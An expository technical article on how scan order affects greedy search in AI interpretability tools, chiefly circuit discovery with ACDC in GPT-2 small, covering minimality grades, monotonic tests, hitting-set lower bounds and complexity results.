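# Order Dependence and Greedy Search in Automated AI Safety Tools

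## How greedy search works and where order enters

Greedy search is a way to look for a good combination of parts when there are too many to check them all. It builds an answer step by step, each time making the choice that looks acceptable or best, and does not revise that choice later. Many tools for studying and testing AI systems work like this. Some remove connections from a neural network until only those that seem to matter for a behaviour remain. Others change a prompt piece by piece, or add one measurement at a time to a predictor.

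Each step starts from whatever the earlier steps left behind, so the sequence in which a tool tests its candidates, its scan order, can affect where the search ends up. Order dependence means a change in the result when only the scan order changes, or the order in which material arrives, while data, model and settings stay fixed. (Greedy decoding, in which a language model generates text by always taking the most probable next word or word fragment, shares the name but is a different matter.)

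### What the tools search for

Circuit discovery represents a network's computation as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an edge links two components when the output of one feeds into the other. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that researchers think carries out a given behaviour.

Researchers find circuits mainly by ablation. They replace the signal of a component or an edge with zero, an average, or the signal from another input, and see what changes. A circuit has high faithfulness if its output stays close to the full model's when they ablate everything outside it.

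Red-teaming is the search for inputs that make a model behave unsafely. In automated red-teaming, software, often another model, does the searching. A judge, which is a model or a classifier, decides whether each output is unsafe. The attack success rate is the share of tested requests for which the search produced an output the judge labeled unsafe.

Prompt optimization searches over the wording of a model's instructions. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a search with a space of possible prompts, a way to score them and a strategy for moving through the space, which returns the best prompt found. In *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) survey the many strategies, which all aim to replace human intuition about wording with systematic trial.

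Feature selection is the process of choosing a few quantities from a large pool of measurements for a predictive model to use. The pool might be a network's internal signals, and the model might predict whether an output is unsafe.

### Why the tools do not try everything

On paper, finding a circuit is a tidy problem. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* gives the 2025 paper's version of it: find the smallest subgraph G′ of the full graph G such that

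L(G′) ≤ L(G) + ε,

where L is the loss, a measure of error on the task, and ε is the error that the researcher will tolerate.

Testing every subgraph is certain to solve this. Each of n components is either in or out, so there are 2ⁿ subsets. For 20 components that is about a million, which a computer can manage. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that much circuit research still uses, has 144 attention heads, and these alone have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) reports 32,923 edges in the same model, so the number of edge subsets has 9,911 digits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) notes that enumeration becomes intractable even for modestly sized graphs.

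There are also too many possible prompts to test them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives about 10⁹⁴ strings of twenty words. Most of them are gibberish, and nobody knows in advance which ones are worth testing.

A greedy pass over the edges of GPT-2 small needs 32,923 tests, one per edge. That saving is the reason for using it.

### Deletion and addition

The deletion loop starts with everything and removes. Hadad and colleagues present it as the standard greedy procedure behind many circuit-discovery methods:

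1. Take the full network and put its components in some order.
2. Ablate the next component on the list, along with everything already removed.
3. If the remaining network still passes the test, leave the component out for good. If it fails, put the component back.
4. Stop at the end of the list.

Step 1 introduces the order, which the procedure needs before it can run. ACDC, a tool built by Conmy and colleagues, applies this loop to edges and works backwards from the network's output. A more thorough version of the procedure rechecks the surviving components repeatedly until no single removal passes, and the computation required can grow with the square of n.

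The test in step 3 can limit either the total error so far or the error each removal adds. ACDC uses the second form, which lets small errors accumulate. With a limit of 0.05 per step, ten removals that add 0.04 each all pass, and together they add 0.40.

The addition loop works in reverse, starting with nothing and adding components until the collection performs the task. A deletion loop tests whether the network can spare a component while nearly all the others are still present, so a component with a good substitute appears dispensable. An addition loop tests what a component contributes when hardly any others are present, so one that needs a partner appears useless if the partner has not yet been added.

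Some tools combine greedy addition with pruning. *LAWFUL* (2026) grows a circuit by repeatedly adding the component that leaves the smallest shortfall from the full model, breaking ties by a fixed component order. It then prunes the circuit in eight random orders and returns the smallest result. Trying several orders is useful because different orders can produce different circuits.

### Taking the first or taking the best

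A greedy search also needs a rule for choosing among candidates. First-improvement search takes the first candidate that passes the test, so the order of the list matters directly. Best-improvement search scores all the candidates at each step and takes the best one, so list order matters only for ties, although early choices still constrain later ones. The deletion loop above is a first-improvement search that counts a removal as an "improvement" if it does little enough damage.

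Best-improvement search requires a lot of computation. On the 32,923 edges of GPT-2 small, re-scoring every remaining edge before each removal could take more than 500 million tests. The extra computation does not always improve the result much. In experiments on a variant of the travelling salesman problem, *Efficient Local Search Algorithms for Known and New Neighborhoods* (2010) found that best-improvement search ran for much longer, with a negligible difference in solution quality. How far this applies to neural networks is an open question, but the amount of computation is enough to explain why tools with many candidates so often take the first that passes.

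A drawback of first-improvement search is that one starting point can lead to many different solutions. Ochoa, Verel and Tomassini (2012), in *First-improvement vs. Best-improvement Local Optima Networks of NK Landscapes*, measured this on artificial problems small enough to map completely. In these problems, a candidate solution is a string of N bits, and each bit's contribution to the score depends on K other bits. The search flips one bit at a time until no single flip raises the score, and the string where it stops is a local optimum.

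From a given start, best-improvement search always reached the same optimum, while first-improvement search could reach several when it scanned in random order. With N = 16 and K = 4, there were 178 local optima on average, and a typical string could lead to nearly 70% of them. Strings with low scores could lead to nearly all the optima, while those with high scores could lead to at most one, so in these problems the order mattered most early in the search. These percentages should not be applied to circuit pruning, because this kind of search can flip a bit back later, while a deletion loop cannot restore what it has removed.

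A common precaution is to shuffle the search order. *Memetic Algorithms Beat Evolutionary Algorithms on the Class of Hurdle Problems* (2018) scans bits in a random order so that their positions do not bias the search. Shuffling stops any one position from being favoured every time, but each run still follows a single order.

Prompt optimizers tend towards best-improvement search. The loop in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) runs the current prompt on training examples, collects the wrong answers, and gives them and the prompt to a language model, which writes revised versions. It then scores these versions on separate validation examples and selects the best. The loop runs for at most three rounds. Reordering the versions within a round doesn't change which one is selected unless two tie for the best score. But the version selected in round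 one determines which mistakes appear in round two, and so which revisions the model writes next.

### Two components that cover for each other

Suppose a deletion loop runs on a network with two components, A and B, and the researcher allows an error of at most 0.05. Removing either component alone raises the error by 0.01, but removing both raises it by 0.50.

| | Scanning A first | Scanning B first |
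|---|---|---|
| First test | Remove A: error 0.01, passes | Remove B: error 0.01, passes |
| Second test | Remove B too: error 0.50, fails | Remove A too: error 0.50, fails |
| Result | B stays | A stays |

Both results pass the test. Someone who sees only the first would conclude that A is irrelevant to the behaviour, and someone who sees only the second would conclude the same of B. In fact, the network needs at least one of the two, which neither circuit shows.

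The addition loop does no better. It starts at an error of 0.50, adds whichever component comes first, which lowers the error to 0.01, and stops. In best-improvement search the components tie, and the list order may well decide which is chosen. If removing A raised the error by 0.009 instead of 0.01, best-improvement deletion would remove A first regardless of list order, but the result would still give the wrong impression of A.

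Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this arrangement an OR gate. They built one in a toy transformer, with two attention heads feeding a function that returns 1 if at least one head is active and 0 if both are ablated. ACDC kept only one head, and the search order determined which. In their AND gate, the output needs both heads. Deletion keeps both because removing either one visibly damages the output, but the addition loop can fail because adding either head alone has no effect.

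Real networks contain something similar. The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should complete "John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a bottle of milk to" with "John". In GPT-2 small, three attention heads known as name movers are largely responsible for writing the correct name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ablated all three. The model's margin in favour of the correct name, originally 2.57, changed by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. When they also ablated the backups, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which first described the backups, reported an even smaller loss of about 5% from removing the three main heads.

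Researchers disagree about how the backup heads work. They are usually thought to switch on when the main heads fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that these heads already oppose the main signal in the intact model, in proportion to its strength, and that ablating the main heads removes this opposition. Seven of the ten heads they could test in the IOI circuit fitted that pattern. The disagreement matters little for a greedy search, because in both accounts the measured effect of removing one head depends on which others have already been removed.

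It is less clear how common such redundancy is. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search for a second circuit in four models. After the first circuit for a concept (whether something is alive) was removed, the same method recovered almost nothing from what was left. That is decent evidence against a compact spare copy of the whole circuit, though the search could have missed a backup spread over many more edges. It is weaker evidence about the A/B case, which requires only one interchangeable pair inside a circuit.

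### Other reasons why results differ

Two runs of a tool can disagree for reasons other than scan order. One is seed dependence, where the result changes when only the random numbers change, such as those that set the starting point or the sampled candidates. In the toy OR gate, EdgePruning, a method that learns which edges to keep by gradual adjustment instead of scanning a list, also kept just one of the two heads, but the choice depended on the initial values of the adjustable weights. Chen and colleagues also compared 30 circuits made with different random seeds in GPT-2 small, and found that those from ACDC and EdgePruning varied more than those from a method that scores every edge separately. They attribute ACDC's variation to search order, but the experiment cannot confirm this because it varied seeds and did not isolate order.

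In practice, the effects of candidate order and random seed can be hard to separate. If a tool uses its seed to shuffle the candidate list, changing the seed also changes the order. To find out whether the order itself matters, a researcher has to vary it while keeping the other random choices fixed.

Data dependence means that the result changes when someone resamples or rewords the example inputs. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, treat these as separate problems. For resampling, they drew four sets of 1,000 examples from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number in their union, so 1 means the circuits are identical and 0 means they share no edges. For rewording, they compared sentence templates for one grammatical task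 in GPT-2 small and found that the circuits fell into two groups with almost no overlap between them. They explain this by saying that the model uses different circuits for different phrasings. If so, the disagreement comes from the model itself, and no improvement to the search would remove it.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, separate effects of the data from effects of the method by changing one at a time. They rerun the same procedure on 100 resamples of the data, and in other experiments they keep the data fixed and vary the procedure. A clean test of order likewise needs to change only the order.

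A greedy search can also be suboptimal without being order-dependent, giving the same poor result under every order. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with six components whose outputs combine by exclusive-or, an operation in which two identical signals cancel out. One component carries the correct answer and would be enough on its own. Two others are identical and cancel each other, another two do the same, and the sixth always outputs zero. Removing one member of a cancelling pair leaves the other uncancelled and spoils the output, so the search can remove only the sixth component. All 720 possible scan orders end with the same five components, four of them unnecessary. A researcher who reshuffled the list to check for order dependence would get the same result every time.

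## When order can change the result, and what greedy search guarantees

Whether reordering the candidates changes the result of a greedy search depends largely on the test that decides if a removal is acceptable. Hadad and colleagues supply most of the theory for circuits. Their results on deletion treat the test as a black box that returns yes or no, so the same reasoning applies to any search that deletes parts from a whole, such as words from a prompt or inputs from a predictor.

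### Four grades of minimal circuit

Call a circuit faithful if it passes whatever test the researcher has set. Researchers usually want a small faithful circuit, because small circuits are easier to understand, but "as small as possible" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues define four grades, from weakest to strongest:

- A **quasi-minimal** circuit is faithful and has at least one component whose removal breaks it.
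- A **locally minimal** circuit is faithful, and removing any single component breaks it.
- A **subset-minimal** circuit is faithful, and removing any group of components breaks it, so no smaller faithful circuit lies inside it.
- A **cardinally minimal** circuit is faithful, and no faithful circuit anywhere in the network has fewer components.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) introduced the weakest grade because it is easy to reach.

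The running example is the toy network that gave the same five components under every scan order. It has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes. Node v₁ carries x₂, nodes v₂ and v₃ both carry x₁, nodes v₄ and v₅ both carry x₁ ⊕ x₂, and v₆ is always 0. Here ⊕ is exclusive-or, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network's output is the exclusive-or of all six nodes, which equals x₂. A circuit is faithful here if it outputs x₂ for all four input combinations when every ablated node is set to 0.

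Of the 64 possible subsets of nodes, 16 are faithful. Sorting them by hand gives these counts:

| Grade | Circuits that reach it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | 16 | all six nodes |
| Locally minimal | 8 | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | 5 | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | 1 | v₁ |

The circuit {v₂, v₄} works because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. Neither node can be removed, yet the circuit is twice as large as necessary and shares no nodes with {v₁}. Two subset-minimal circuits can therefore be completely different explanations of how the network works.

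### Three ways to delete, and what each costs

Besides the one-pass loop and the version that repeats it until nothing more can be removed, Hadad and colleagues describe a binary search, taken from Adolfi and colleagues, that takes much less computation. It first deletes the first half of the list at once. If the rest of the network passes, the search tries deleting a longer stretch of the list, and if it fails, a shorter one. The search stops when it finds a stretch that can be deleted with the network still passing, but not if the next component is deleted too.

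| Procedure | Tests for n components | Tests for 32,923 edges | What it guarantees under any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | about log₂ n | at most 16 | a quasi-minimal circuit |
| One pass | n | 32,923 | passes through a quasi-minimal circuit on the way |
| Repeated passes | up to n(n + 1)/2 | up to 542 million | a locally minimal circuit |

The guarantee for one pass is weak because a component that fails its test early can become removable later. Suppose component P only suppresses component Q, and the task needs neither. If the loop tests P first, removing it leaves Q active and the test fails, so the loop keeps P. The loop then removes Q, which leaves P with nothing to suppress, but the loop doesn't test P again. Testing Q first would have removed both. A second pass would also remove P, so the order dependence in this case comes from stopping after one pass.

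### The exclusive-or example by hand

Repetition does not help the six-node network. Applying exclusive-or to the same signal twice cancels it, so deleting a node changes the output from x₂ to x₂ ⊕ (that node's signal):

- deleting v₁ leaves x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0, which fails;
- deleting v₂ or v₃ leaves x₂ ⊕ x₁, which fails;
- deleting v₄ or v₅ leaves x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₂ = x₁, which fails;
- deleting v₆ leaves x₂, which passes.

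Since v₆ never affects the output, the other five tests come out the same whether they happen before or after its removal. Every order therefore ends with v₁ to v₅, and so does every number of passes. The paper's appendix describes this five-node circuit as quasi-minimal and not minimal in any stricter sense. By the paper's own definition it is locally minimal too, since each of the five single deletions breaks it. (The full set of six nodes is a proper example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal.)

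So agreement across orders is no evidence that a circuit is small, or that the nodes in it do anything useful.

Ordinary arithmetic can cause the same problem as exclusive-or. Hadad and colleagues build a family of networks in which one hidden unit carries the answer x, and in each of m further pairs of units, one adds a quantity and the other subtracts it. Removing only one unit of a pair makes the output wrong, so greedy deletion keeps all 2m + 1 hidden units, although one would be enough. Since m can be any size, there is no limit on how much larger than necessary the greedy result can be.

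Other searches do better on the toy network. A search that also tested pairs of nodes would delete v₂ with v₃, then v₄ with v₅, leaving only v₁. GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges, which make about 542 million pairs, and the effects of edges in larger groups might cancel as well. Best-improvement addition finds v₁ in its first step, because v₁ alone is right on all four inputs and every other node alone is right on two.

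The cruder binary search does depend on order in this example, and it sometimes does better than one-at-a-time deletion. With the nodes listed from v₁ to v₆, it fails to delete the first three together or v₁ alone, and it returns all six. With the order v₁, v₂, v₄, v₆, v₃, v₅, it can delete the first three together because their signals cancel, and it ends with {v₃, v₅}. One-at-a-time deletion cannot reach that circuit from the full network under any order.

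### Monotonicity

The problem in the toy network is that adding v₂ to the faithful circuit {v₁} makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues call a test monotonic if, whenever a circuit passes, every larger circuit containing it also passes.

With a monotonic test, a single pass always ends in a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the pass ends with a circuit C that contains a smaller faithful circuit C′. Let c be any component that is in C but not in C′. When the search tested c, everything in C was still in place, so the network without c still contained all of C′. By monotonicity that network was faithful, so the search would have deleted c. But c is in the final circuit, so no such C′ can exist. Monotonicity also means that a component the search could not delete when it was first tested cannot be deleted later, so a second pass would remove nothing.

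The proof holds for every scan order, but different orders can still return different circuits. In the earlier worked example, where A and B are interchangeable and the test is monotonic, the two orders return two different subset-minimal circuits.

Order can also change the size of the result. Suppose a generalist component can do a whole job alone, while nine specialists each do a ninth of it and can replace the generalist only together. If the loop tests the generalist first, it deletes the generalist and must then keep all nine specialists. If it tests any specialist first, it deletes that specialist, and then it must keep the generalist and can delete the other eight specialists. The resulting circuits, one with nine components and one with a single component, are both subset-minimal. In a random order, the generalist comes before all nine specialists one time in ten, so five random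 shuffles would miss the larger circuit about 59% of the time.

Each subset-minimal circuit is the result of some order. If the circuit's own components are at the end of the list, the loop deletes everything else before it reaches them. So under a monotonic test, order can change the result exactly when the network has more than one subset-minimal circuit.

Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, gives a condition under which there is only one smallest sufficient set. The paper is about which inputs a fixed decision system can do without, such as a controller's sensors, and not about internal components. Keeping an extra input never destroys information, so the test is automatically monotonic. The condition is that whenever two sets of inputs are each sufficient, the inputs they share are sufficient too. Deletion then finds the smallest set in any order.

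Simas proves that this holds whenever every combination of input values can occur. It can fail when some combinations cannot occur. For example, if a controller has two hazard sensors that always agree, either one is enough, and the order of deletion determines which one is kept. If the sensors can disagree, the controller needs both, so the order no longer matters.

The condition about shared members applies to sets in general, including sets of circuit components, and redundancy violates it. If components A and B are redundant, {A} and {B} are each sufficient but share no members. More varied data can remove the ambiguity for sensors, but if either of two circuit components can replace the other on every input, they will stay interchangeable however much data a researcher collects.

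### Making a test monotonic

Common faithfulness tests are not guaranteed to be monotonic. In the toy network, setting ablated nodes to zero breaks monotonicity. A trained network may also contain components that work against each other, as Ahmad and colleagues argue the backup heads do in the IOI circuit.

Hadad and colleagues design a test that is monotonic under stated conditions. It uses a verifier, a program that tries to prove a statement about every input in a continuous region instead of checking a sample. The circuit must stay close to the full model for every input near a given image, whatever values the ablated components take within the range they can produce on nearby images. Adding a component to the circuit fixes that component at its true value. The test already covered that value, so the worst case cannot get worse.

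The argument needs two conditions. First, the region that supplies the ablation values must include the region on which the circuit runs. Second, any mixture of component values from different inputs must be one that some single input could produce. The second condition is hard to meet because the first layer's values in a layered network determine the second's, so combining the first layer from one image with the second layer from another will usually give values that no single image produces. A researcher can meet the first condition by choosing the regions, as in the paper's experiments, but this does not ensure the second. The theorem's guarantee of subset-minimality therefore may not hold for the trained networks.

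### A lower bound on circuit size

A subset-minimal circuit may still be far from the smallest, as in the example of the nine specialists. Hadad and colleagues offer a way to measure the gap using blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal from the full network breaks faithfulness. Under a monotonic test, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set. A faithful circuit that avoided a blocking set would lie inside the network that remains after removing that set. By monotonicity, the remaining network would also be faithful, which contradicts the definition of a blocking set.

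A collection that includes at least one member of each set on a list is called a hitting set. The smallest hitting set for all the blocking sets is a cardinally minimal circuit. The method approaches it from below:

1. Test the removal of every single component, then every pair, then every group of three, and record the groups that break the network.
2. After each size, use a solver to find the smallest hitting set for the list so far.
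3. If that hitting set passes the faithfulness test as a circuit, stop, because it is a smallest possible circuit.
4. If it fails, its size is still a lower bound, and a longer list of blocking sets can raise the bound.

In the specialist example, no single removal breaks the network, but removing the generalist along with any one specialist does. This gives nine blocking pairs, and the generalist hits them all because it is in every pair. It passes the test, so the search ends. If a greedy run had returned the nine specialists, this result would show that its set was nine times larger than necessary.

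The method's guarantee of finding the minimum depends on monotonicity. In the exclusive-or network, removing any one of v₁ to v₅ breaks the output, so each node is a blocking set by itself. The smallest hitting set therefore contains all five nodes. Because this set passes the test, the method would certify five nodes as the minimum, although the true minimum is one.

The drawback is the number of groups to test. A network of 34 components has 6,579 groups of up to three, while the edges of GPT-2 small form about six trillion groups of exactly three. The tests within one group size do not depend on each other, so many processors can share them. A greedy loop cannot be divided this way because each test starts from the result of the previous one.

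### What the experiments on small networks found

Hadad and colleagues ran the one-pass loop on four small vision networks: one for handwritten digits (MNIST), one for everyday objects (CIFAR-10), one for traffic signs (GTSRB) and one for guiding a taxiing aircraft from runway images (TaxiNet). One version of the loop tested each deletion on a few sample images. The other had to prove that the circuit would stay close to the model for all small perturbations of those images. They then checked how many of the first version's circuits met the stricter standard.

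| Network | Components | Average size, sampled test | Share that met the stricter standard | Average size, proved test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 |

All the circuits from the second version met the standard, as the method guarantees. They were only slightly larger but took far longer to find, about ten minutes on MNIST instead of a third of a second.

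These runs all scanned from the later layers to the earlier ones, with a fixed numbering inside each layer. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that the order influences the circuit, but they report no runs with a different order. They do show how much the test matters when the order stays the same. On MNIST, the overlap (IoU) between the sampled and the proved circuits was about 0.9 for the smallest perturbations and fell towards 0.5 for the largest, where the proved circuits contained nearly 29 of the 34 neurons.

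A separate experiment compared the search procedures on 50 individual MNIST images, using the combined test and blocking sets of at most three components. Binary search was the fastest and found the largest circuits. The one-pass loop was slower and found smaller ones, and the hitting-set method was the slowest. No circuit was smaller than its lower bound, and some one-pass circuits matched it. If the test was monotonic, no other order could have found a smaller circuit for those images, though one could have found a different circuit of the same size. Where a circuit was larger than its bound, the greedy search may have missed a smaller circuit, or the bound may have been too low because it used blocking sets of at most three components.

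### How hard the exact problem is

Adolfi and colleagues give strong reasons to doubt that a better algorithm could find the smallest circuit quickly and so make order irrelevant. They study multi-layer perceptrons, the plain layered networks that also form part of every transformer, and treat each neuron as a component.

Their basic problem is to decide whether a network has a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the full model on one given input. This problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would yield fast methods for thousands of other problems that no one has been able to solve quickly. If the circuit has to match the model on every possible input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which theorists believe is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out a counterexample among all inputs.

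Settling for an approximately smallest circuit does not help either, because Adolfi and colleagues rule out five kinds of efficient approximation under standard assumptions. Keeping the network shallow or the requested circuit small also does not help. The problem is W[1]-hard for these quantities, which is the usual evidence that no algorithm can confine the rapid growth in running time to them. Counting the minimal circuits is also intractable, so in general we cannot expect to compute how many rival answers a network contains.

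By contrast, a quasi-minimal circuit is easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues argue that tools like ACDC are well suited to this easier problem and unlikely to solve the hard ones. They think this partly explains why such tools return circuits with superfluous parts and vary so much between tasks and settings. They leave open how hard it is to find a minimal circuit of any size. If the test is monotonic, one pass finds such a circuit in n tests.

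These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the experimental evidence so far is against it.

The hardness results also remain valid even though OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis was a long-standing assumption about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve the logic problem 3-SAT. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point out in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that NP-complete problems still have no polynomial-time algorithm if P ≠ NP. The W[1] results rest on another assumption, FPT ≠ W[1]. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies FPT ≠ W[1], so its refutation removed one source of support for that assumption, but Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, still treats FPT ≠ W[1] as the standard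 assumption of the field.

The new algorithms also do not make circuit search faster in practice. Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating the single-input problem into a satisfiability problem like 3-SAT and running existing solvers on it. But Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the faster 3-SAT algorithm does not speed up NP problems in general, because a translation can greatly increase the number of variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any formula that could fit in a computer's memory.

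### Adding items under diminishing returns

Greedy addition does have one famous guarantee, which George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978. It concerns best-improvement search that picks k items one at a time to maximise a score f. The empty set must score zero, and adding an item must never lower the score. Returns must also diminish, meaning that an item adds at least as much to a small collection as to a larger one that contains it:

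f(S ∪ {x}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {x}) − f(T), whenever S ⊆ T and x is not in T.

Under these conditions, the greedy selection scores at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best score that any k items could achieve. At each step, adding all k items of the best selection would close the remaining gap to the best score. Because returns diminish, at least one of those items must close at least 1/k of the gap, and the greedy choice does at least as well as that item. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the gap is left, which is always less than 1/e. For two items, the guarantee is 75%.

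List order can still break ties, but the bound holds however ties are broken. First-improvement search has no such bound, because it may accept a nearly worthless item that comes early in the list.

Components that work only in combination violate the third condition. Suppose A and B together score 1 and either alone scores 0. Then B adds nothing to an empty circuit but adds 1 to a circuit that contains A, so its return grows. If two other components add 0.01 each, a greedy search for two components picks those and scores 0.02, when A and B would have scored 1. Networks can contain such components, so the theorem does not conflict with the finding that small circuits are hard even to approximate.

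In the earlier worked example of redundancy, B lowers the error by 0.49 when the circuit is empty and by 0.01 when A is already there, so returns diminish and greedy addition gets a good score. But the theorem applies only to the score. It gives no reason to prefer A to B, and it doesn't show that the circuit has left out a working substitute.

It also does not cover deletion, where redundancy makes the second removal lower the score far more than the first. Deletion can do badly even when all three conditions hold. This happens in the earlier example of the generalist and nine specialists if each specialist also contributes 0.001 that no other component provides. Best-improvement addition, when choosing one component, picks the generalist and scores 1. Best-improvement deletion removes the generalist first, because it is the only component whose removal does not lower the score. When one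 specialist is left, the score is about 0.11, regardless of the order of the list.

Gong and colleagues' ablations of the name movers and their backups show rising costs of this kind in a trained network.

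## Pruning a circuit one edge at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) is the version of the deletion loop that researchers run on language models. Conmy and colleagues built it to automate what people had been doing by hand, which was to start at the model's output, find the connections into it that matter, and follow those back towards the input. Researchers still use it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) prefers it to two faster methods that estimate the importance of every edge from gradients. In models above 160 million parameters, one of these methods recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC recovered 79–99% with circuits of the same size.

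### The graph

Each attention head and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) in a transformer adds its output to a running total, which later components take as input. Because the total is a sum, every earlier component can be treated as having its own edge to every later one. A researcher can then change what one component contributes to the input of one later component while leaving the other edges alone.

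GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and each head has three inputs, called query, key and value. Each of these inputs receives an edge from the embedding (the encoded input text) and from every component in earlier layers, which makes 31,320 edges. Another 1,014 edges lead into the MLPs, 157 lead into the output, and 432 join the queries, keys and values to their own heads. The total is 32,923.

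### The scan and the test

A run needs two sets of prompts. For the IOI task, one set contains sentences such as the one about John and Mary. In the other set, a third person does the giving: Alice and Bob go to the store, but Charlie hands over the milk, so neither Alice nor Bob is the right answer. ACDC first runs the model on the second set and stores all the signals. It then proceeds as follows:

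1. Sort the nodes from output to input.
2. At the current node, take the next incoming edge and replace its signal with the stored one. All earlier removals stay in place.
3. Compare the pruned network's predictions with the full model's. If the error has risen by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. When the node has no untested inputs left, move to the next node.

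Each edge is tested once. The test can either replace the edge's signal with one from another prompt, which is called interchange ablation, or set the signal to zero. Conmy and colleagues tried both and prefer interchange ablation, because zeroing the signal can push a network into states that it never reaches in normal use.

The error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the full model gives each possible next token w (a word or word fragment) the probability P(w), and the pruned network gives it Q(w), then

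D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) ln(P(w) / Q(w)),

summed over all tokens. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. ACDC averages it over the prompts. Writing G for the full model and H for the network as pruned so far, the test for an edge e is

D(G‖H without e) − D(G‖H) < τ.

A made-up case with only two possible tokens shows how this behaves. Say the full model gives "John" 80% and "Mary" 20%.

| Pruned network's probability for "John" | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
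|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the full model | 0.044 | 0 | 0.026 | 0.092 |

Conmy and colleagues used τ = 0.0575 for one of their IOI runs. Suppose two edges both support "John", and removing either one lowers its probability by ten points, whatever else is missing. The first removal raises the divergence by 0.026 and passes, but the second raises it by another 0.066 and fails, so whichever edge is tested second stays in the circuit. The order matters because the divergence grows faster than the shift in probability, not because either edge is a backup for the other.

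Now suppose edge A adds 20 points to the probability of "John" and edge B subtracts 10. If ACDC tests A first, removing it lowers the probability from 80% to 60%, which fails the test, so ACDC keeps A. Removing B then raises the probability to 90%, which passes, so ACDC removes B. If ACDC tests B first, it removes B, and removing A then moves the probability from 90% to 70%. That lowers the divergence, so ACDC removes A too. The second order gives a smaller circuit that is also closer to the full model.

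GPT-2 small has opposing parts of this kind. Its IOI circuit includes "negative" heads that lower the correct name's logit, and ACDC recovered them only at very low thresholds.

### A limit on each step, none on the total

The deletion results in the previous section assume a test whose yes-or-no result depends only on the circuit being tested. The result of ACDC's test depends on how much a single removal changes the output. In the made-up case, a removal that lowers the probability of "John" from 80% to 60% fails, but three removals that lower it to 73%, then 67%, then 60% each pass.

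The full model has zero divergence from itself, so the final circuit's divergence is the sum of the changes from each removal. Each removal adds less than τ, so the total must be less than τ times the number of removals. In one IOI run with τ = 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 edges and removed about 32,000, which gives a limit of about 127.

A divergence limit of 127 is too high to be useful. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so even a network that gave every token equal probability would have a divergence of at most ln 50,257, or about 10.8.

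The actual total divergence is much lower than the limit, though well above the threshold. Conmy and colleagues also ran ACDC on a small four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions. With τ = 0.005, it removed 1,119 of 1,377 edges, so the limit was 5.6. The actual divergence was 0.33, which is still 66 times τ. The threshold alone is not enough to determine how faithful an ACDC circuit is, so the finished circuit has to be measured.

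### The order of a node's inputs

Scanning from output to input doesn't fully determine the order in which edges are tested. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so none comes before another in the computation. Each node also has many inputs (the output has 157), and these can be tested in any order. Conmy and colleagues call the order of a node's inputs a hyperparameter, a setting the user chooses, and say that it affected their results in one case.

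That case was induction, the task of continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The model had two layers of eight heads and 305 edges. In an appendix, Conmy and colleagues report that going through the heads in increasing order of index "was important to achieve better results", but they don't say how much better.

The remark matters because they also used the induction task to compare ACDC with two rival methods, measuring the divergence each achieved for a given number of edges. ACDC had what they call a slight advantage for circuits of more than 20 edges, but they had chosen its scan order after seeing those same results. Without the curve for the opposite order, a reader cannot tell whether the advantage depends on that choice.

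A head's index is an arbitrary label. Renumbering the heads within a layer, and moving their weights with them, would not change what the model computes. If increasing order works better than decreasing order on one trained model, that is an accident of how its heads are numbered, and there is no reason to expect the same result on another model.

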